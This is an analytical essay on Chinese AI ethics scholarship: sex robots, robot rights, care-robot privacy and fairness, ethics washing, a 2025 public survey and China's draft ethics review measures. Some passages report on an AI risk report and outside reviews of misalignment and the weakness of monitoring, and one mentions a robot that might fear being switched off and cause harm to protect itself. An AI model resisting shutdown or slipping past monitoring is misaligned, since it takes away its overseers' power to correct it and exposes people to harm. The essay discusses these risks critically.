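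Users are deceived if they believe that the robot loves them, even if they half know better and prefer not to think about it. There is also a fear that users will become isolated because they stop looking for human company. *Sexual tools rather than perfect partners* (Xu, 2024) discusses Fan Ruiping's Confucian response that a sex robot cannot be a perfect partner and that people should not regard it as one. Xu asks whether this would still hold for a robot that also did the housework and gave emotional support, how to prevent obsessive use, and whether Confucians could accept a couple using such a robot together as a tool.

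Du suggests that research should build on positive sexuality, positive psychology and positive technology. A sex robot built as an artificial moral agent, as Du proposes, might decline to act out an assault, or remind a user who declares his love that it has no feelings. This would help with deception and perhaps with objectification, but much less with consent. If a manufacturer programs the robot to agree sometimes and refuse at other times, the manufacturer has chosen both answers, and some users would treat a refusal as something to override. Du's minimum standard for developing and using the robots matters here because it can ban a product when programming the robot to behave well would not be enough.

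Du's 2017 paper denies that a robot can bear moral responsibility independently. Calling these robots moral agents contradicts that claim on Taylor's definition, because answering for one's conduct is part of being an agent. The two are consistent on the weaker definition, under which an explicit agent applies moral principles and the people who built and sold it answer for how well it does so. Du needs the weaker definition and should say so, since a company whose robot hurt somebody could otherwise argue that the robot was a moral agent and had made its own decision.

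### Can a machine be wronged?

Du also wrote a paper titled 论机器人权利 ("On the rights of robots"), probably in 2015. Searches found neither its text nor an abstract, so the rights Du would grant robots, and their grounds and limits, are unconfirmed.

Yang Tongjin sets out a case for extending moral concern to robots, as environmental ethics extended it to animals, plants and ecosystems. Yang means social robots far more advanced than today's, comparable to Ava in the film *Ex Machina*. Yang finds four grounds in the literature for extending moral concern to them.

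1. People who abuse robots will get used to cruelty and turn it on other people. Aquinas and Kant argued in this way against cruelty to animals.
2. Abusing a robot damages the abuser's own character. Kant thought that a man who shoots his old dog because it can no longer serve him damages the humanity in himself.
3. If a robot behaves enough like a person, people should treat it like one, because they only ever know each other's minds through behaviour.
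4. People and robots will form one community, and a community that exploits some of its members is unhealthy.

The first two grounds are the easiest to accept, but they don't give the robot moral status. When Boston Dynamics released a video of employees hitting its Atlas robot with a hockey stick, many viewers were uncomfortable. If the employees did anything wrong, these two grounds would explain it by the harm the blows might do to the employees or to the people they meet later. The same reasoning would apply to a realistic doll. The first ground also needs evidence that cruelty carries over from machines to people, and Yang offers only a comparison with the common worry about violent video games.

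The third ground would give robots status in their own right. Part of Yang's support for it is that people judge a company by what it does, without asking about its inner motives, and Yang suggests judging robots the same way. This is a fair way to assess conduct, but it does not show that either can suffer, and making a being suffer is the most obvious way to wrong it. The fourth ground assumes that robots are members of the community, which its opponents deny.

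Under Yang's proposal, robots that reason morally would be "imperfect" agents, like adolescents, with some moral rights but not all. Human adults would supervise and educate them. Duties to different kinds of moral patient would also vary in strength.

Other writers make moral status depend on how people and robots interact. In Hou's survey, Dai Yibin denies that AI can be a moral agent, because it has no mental states, but allows that it might become a moral patient as a "quasi-other". To qualify, a robot would have to either master language and actively engage with somebody, as when it nurses an old person, or have a meaningful relationship with a person. Chen Xiaoping reports that people who took part in an experiment with Jiajia, a conversational robot built at USTC, clearly felt that it was neither a person nor a thing. This is useful evidence of how people react to such robots, but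 people can be wrong about what the robots are.

In a March 2025 article in *Xinmin Weekly*, the philosopher Yang Qingfeng rejects a purely instrumental view of humanoid robots and would treat them as "potential others". Yang wants basic principles on how far humanoids may interact with people and how much room they have for rights, and wants their fundamental settings strictly aligned with human values. Beyond that, Yang argues, people should not restrict the robots' capacity to evolve and should leave them some space for unsupervised learning. This freedom is hard to reconcile with Du's preference for verification, because inspectors would have to check a machine that keeps changing. The article also mentions the risk that a robot might come to fear being switched off and do harm to protect itself.

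Many researchers think all of this is a mistake. Gunkel, who takes the subject seriously, lists some of the dismissals in *2020: The Year of Robot Rights*: the roboticist Noel Sharkey called robot rights "a bit of a fairy tale", and the philosopher Luciano Floridi called the debate "distracting and irresponsible". In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) deny that robots are the kind of thing that could have rights, and would rather talk about human welfare. They see a robot as something that people make and use, and think concern for it draws attention away from the people it affects.

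The case is convincing for the care robot with the tablet. Nothing about the robot suggests that it can suffer or that it minds what happens to it, and its makers designed it to speak fluently. The case is less convincing when applied to every possible machine. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that there could be artificial beings that differ from humans in no morally relevant way, and that these would deserve similar consideration. They add that people would probably owe such beings something extra for having created them, as parents do their children. A critic who rejects this argument has to show that being an artefact matters in itself, or that no artefact could have the relevant features.

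Granting machines rights too early would also harm people. If the care robot had a right not to be switched off, a nurse who found it pushing pills on a frightened resident would have to justify stopping it. A modest rule against abusing robots in public, which Yang Tongjin's first two grounds could support, would not prevent the nurse from switching it off.

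## Safety, privacy and fairness

A machine is safe if it is unlikely to cause serious harm, whether it breaks down, works as intended or is deliberately misused. Privacy is a person's control over who learns what about them. Fairness means that people with the same claim get the same treatment and nobody does worse because of something irrelevant, such as their accent.

Suppose a man of eighty lives alone with a care robot that films him so it can call his daughter if he falls. Many falls happen in the bathroom, so filming him there would make him safer but take away some of his privacy. The maker could have the robot process the film itself and send out only the alarm. That protects most of his privacy, but the company's engineers then can't study the falls the robot missed. Suppose also that it misses more falls among people who use walking frames. To discover this, the company has to record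 who uses one, and the obvious fix is to collect more film of them, so the people the robot serves worst would have to give up the most privacy.

### Limits, design and supervision

Du wrote a paper on AI safety, 人工智能安全问题及其解决进路 ("AI safety problems and approaches to solving them"), probably in 2016. Searches found neither its text nor an abstract, so its proposals are unconfirmed. Two later papers give some idea of what Du would recommend. The one on sex robots combines limits on the product with ethical design and wider safeguards. In *The Ethical Washing in AI and Its Governance*, Yang and Du (2025) write that clear red lines help prevent ethical risks. Their examples come from an early draft of the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which would have ruled out lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people cannot understand or control.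 The final guidelines of 2019 left these red lines out.

A limit on what a machine can do works even if its software is badly designed. A care robot that cannot lock doors will never lock the man in. But somebody has to know in advance which ability is dangerous, and the limit also removes the ability's benefits. Ethical design can keep more of them, for example by having the robot stop filming when the man undresses, if engineers can tell whether the design has worked. Supervisors can catch what the designers missed, such as the unequal record on falls, but usually only after somebody has been harmed, unless they have the power to delay a product's release.

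Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on all of these. In its discussion of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to run through a model's behaviour unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

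METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

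This is awkward for Du's measures, because the reviewers relied most on a limit in the models' abilities, which nobody had set and which will disappear, perhaps soon, as the models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automating AI research. A red line of the kind Yang and Du want would at least settle beforehand what a company must do, or stop doing, once a model can do more. The reviews show that one leading developer could not yet give outsiders good enough evidence that ethical design had succeeded, but they don't show that ethical design fails.

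They also show how much supervision depends on access. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. It did redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but the public, which could not rely on Anthropic's word, then has to rely on METR's for what the redacted evidence shows.

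### Privacy and fairness in Du's later work

What Du's book says about privacy and fairness is unconfirmed, and all the evidence below is later than the book's probable date. The question about a "post-privacy era" in *AI伦理十日谈* comes from Li's account of that book, and Du may answer it differently. Li raises it because AI depends on huge amounts of data, which makes privacy a problem for the whole population. The term "post-privacy" conflates losing control over information with no longer caring about it. For example, the man with the robot might accept the camera because of his falls but still be furious if an insurance company obtained the footage.

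In the ethics washing paper, Yang and Du observe that a company's false promise to protect privacy can lead to a worse intrusion than no promise, because users who believe it may upload data they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The man might allow filming in the bathroom because the brochure says the film never leaves the house, when he would otherwise have shut the door.

The best source on fairness is the June 2026 paper on medical AI, in which Lü and Du argue that paternalistic systems not only restrict patients and doctors but can also make medical decisions less reliable and less fair. In a hypothetical case, a hospital's system advises against hip operations for people over eighty who live alone, because such patients recovered badly in the past. Most of them had nobody to look after them afterwards, but one man's daughter is ready to move in with him. If he and his doctor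 cannot challenge the advice by pointing this out, he loses an operation that another patient with the same prospects would get.

But doctors have prejudices too, and a system that applies the same criteria to everybody may be fairer. Lü and Du would leave doctors moderate authority, which would help the man with the hip but also let a prejudiced doctor overrule good advice. A hospital could guard against that by recording when doctors depart from the system's advice and comparing how often they do so for different groups of patients.

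### Ethics washing

The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi adapted the idea of ethics washing from greenwashing, in which a company misleads customers about its environmental record. In Yang and Du's account, a company whose product raises an ethical problem does something that won't solve it, then uses misleading information to present this as a solution. Their definition requires hypocrisy in motive, which here is the wish to mislead, and falsity in outcome, which is the mere appearance of a solution. One of their examples is a well-known video site whose management repeatedly declared support for climate policy while its algorithm recommended large amounts of climate misinformation.

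They consider ethics washing more flexible than greenwashing and harder to spot. Everyone agrees that protecting the environment is good, but AI ethics has many competing sets of principles, and a company can pick whichever fits what it already does. They also mention the ethics committees that many technology companies have set up. Little is known about how these work or what they achieve, and people suspect that some are only for show.

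They attribute ethics washing to the interests of four groups. Manufacturers want to appear ethical at low cost, and this is cheaper than applying principles that nobody can be sure work in practice. The scholars and company experts who write the principles have reputations to build, and some of them depend on the industry. Consumers want their rights and safety protected, and public authorities want order. Both are alarmed by AI and sceptical about the principles, so they demand reassurance, which ethics washing provides. It works because manufacturers know far more about their products than anyone else does, and because checking their claims is expensive even for a government.

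The most interesting claim in this account is that consumers and authorities help cause ethics washing. Harcourt (2026) makes a related point in *Expert Comment*, warning that criticism of AI can hide people's own responsibility for the values these systems embody. The claim about consumers needs a limit, though, because someone who wants to hear that his camera is harmless creates a demand for reassurance but doesn't ask anyone to lie to him.

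Yang and Du divide their remedies into external and internal ones. The external remedies are meant to narrow the gaps in knowledge and cost:

- Universities and public bodies should teach people about the ethics of technology.
- Manufacturers should disclose how they design and test for ethics, as far as trade secrets allow.
- Public bodies should help consumers to gather evidence and pursue complaints.
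- The law should contain technical rules for testing, assessing and tracing products, and third parties should take part in supervision.

The internal remedies concern moral psychology. Before anything goes wrong, teachers and the media should encourage realistic expectations of AI ethics, and developers should involve everyone a product affects. After people discover a deception, its victims should get psychological help, and the authorities should rebuild the public's moral confidence.

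Oddly, nearly all of these internal remedies are aimed at the public. The definition places the fault in the company's motive, yet none of these remedies would make an insincere company sincere. The external remedies do more to address motive, because a company has less to gain from pretending if somebody is likely to check. Rebuilding confidence before those checks exist could even do harm, because distrust is a sensible response to having been deceived.

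Yang and Du also want ethicists to have more influence. They complain that the expert group behind the European guidelines had only four ethicists and 48 other members, mainly from research institutions and industry. More ethicists might have kept the red lines in the guidelines. But by the paper's own account, ethicists also have interests, so they would need oversight too.

### Detecting an insincere motive

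An outsider can often establish falsity in outcome by comparing what a company promised with what it did. For example, if a brochure says that film from a care robot won't reach the company's servers, finding the film there shows that the brochure was false. Hypocrisy is much harder to establish, because the marketing department may have misunderstood the engineers. Similarly, a company may set up a weak ethics committee out of cynicism or incompetence. *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (2025), an article in the Canadian Journal of Philosophy, takes its title from this problem and is partly about merely symbolic ethics offices.

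One test is whether the company keeps commitments that cost it money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports an exchange that shows the limits of this test. Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies, had listed conduct by Anthropic that seemed to conflict with its concern for safety, including its decision to abandon unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly things it had done for safety, such as backing a Californian AI law and building strong safeguards against biological weapons. Amodei accepted that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes, and that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every item on his own list. A reader's trust in the company therefore determines whether the two lists look like a sincere firm's compromises or an attempt to buy a good reputation.

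Yang and Du have better evidence from inside Microsoft. They cite members of an ethics team the company disbanded, who said that competition had made its leaders impatient with long-term ethical questions. Even so, the leaders may have meant what they said earlier and then changed their minds. It is also unclear whose motive counts, since the ethics team was presumably sincere. Yang and Du answer that the profit motive prevails in the end. This explains what companies do, but it does not prove that any particular statement was a pretence.

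A company's reaction when somebody points out a false claim may be the most useful sign of whether the claim was a mistake or hypocrisy. If the robot's maker corrects the brochure and deletes the film, it probably made a mistake, but if it leaves the brochure unchanged, it can no longer plead ignorance. A regulator usually does not need to decide which it was, because it can order the company to correct a false claim whatever the motive. It can reserve the accusation of hypocrisy for cases in which it has documents or witnesses.

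### What the Chinese public is sensitive to

A survey published alongside the ethics washing paper makes it possible to compare these concerns with public opinion. Zhang, Zhou and Zheng (2025), of Southeast University in Nanjing, collected 1,052 valid responses to an online questionnaire in 2023 for *Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public*. They found respondents in several ways, including choosing them by judgement, taking whoever was available and asking people to recruit others. About half of the respondents were women. About 19% used AI every day, and 26% rarely or never did.

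Respondents rated the importance of nine values. The researchers then used a statistical model called MIMIC ("multiple indicators, multiple causes") to estimate each person's overall sensitivity to AI's values, which they could not measure directly. They based this estimate on three other answers, about how widespread, important and lasting the person thinks these values are. They also used the model to calculate how well each of the nine ratings predicts this sensitivity when the other eight stay the same.

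Transparency was the strongest predictor, followed by fair algorithms, job security and clear responsibility. Human agency, emotional balance and the choice of values came next. Information security, which includes privacy, and the environment had no statistically significant effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that neither has attracted wide concern yet, and suggest that better laws and data protection may explain the result for information security.

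That conclusion doesn't follow. A rating can predict overall sensitivity poorly because nearly everyone gives a similar answer, even a high one. The nine values' average ratings ranged from 3.48 to 3.79 out of 5, so respondents rated information security at most about 0.3 below transparency. The researchers themselves attribute the greater sensitivity of people aged 56 and over partly to their strong concern for personal data. Their sampling method is also a weak basis for claims about the Chinese public as a whole.

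The survey supports Du's interest in fairness and responsibility, and the high ranking of transparency is consistent with the external remedies for ethics washing. But the survey barely covers safety. The only value under the researchers' heading of "life and safety" is job security, and they did not ask about injuries or loss of control.

### China's ethics review measures

In 2025 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, with other departments, published draft trial measures for managing the ethics of AI research and development and invited comments. Zhu Yue (2025), in *人工智能时代的科技伦理*, an October newspaper article by a legal scholar at Tongji, describes the main provisions. Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies would be responsible for the ethics of their own AI work, and those with the means should set up an ethics committee with technical,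 ethical and legal expertise. Reviewers would concentrate on five points:

- fairness and justice
- whether people can control and trust the system
- transparency and explainability
- whether responsibility is traceable
- the qualifications of the staff

Three of these match values near the top of the survey, but job security, which came third, is missing. Privacy also has no heading of its own, although China has a separate law on personal information. Highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health would need a second review by experts. A care robot that decided by itself when to call an ambulance could well fall under this rule, while one that only sent video to the daughter probably would not.

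Under the draft, organisations should also keep logs of their data, algorithms, models and systems, so that investigators can find where something went wrong and who was responsible. Du proposed something similar in 2017 as a remedy for organised irresponsibility. The value of the committees is more doubtful, because each organisation would appoint its own reviewers, and Yang and Du suspect that company committees are for show. They nevertheless expect ethics review, as it matures, to do much to close the gap in knowledge between manufacturers and regulators. That will depend on whether anyone outside the organisation can read the logs.

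Zhu contrasts the draft with the European Union's AI Act, which puts law above ethics and has no comparable ethics review. Du seems to favour the Chinese emphasis. He planned the group of papers that included the survey and the ethics washing paper, and the editor's note to that group calls ethical governance more flexible and agile than legal governance. Flexibility also helps a company that wants to choose its own principles, so the logs and the second review matter more than the list of five points.

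Searches found no final version of the measures, so it is unconfirmed whether they are in force. The ministry launched a pilot programme for ethics review in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务先导计划启动* (2026). By late August it was organising reviews in several cities, as the Beijing News reported in *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026). In July it helped to issue an international action plan on AI ethics. According to Xinhua's *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布* (2026), the ministry will encourage developers to share techniques for protecting privacy and correcting bias, and will work to protect the rights of older and disabled people. The plan calls on other countries to act according to their own circumstances, so they can choose how much of it to adopt.
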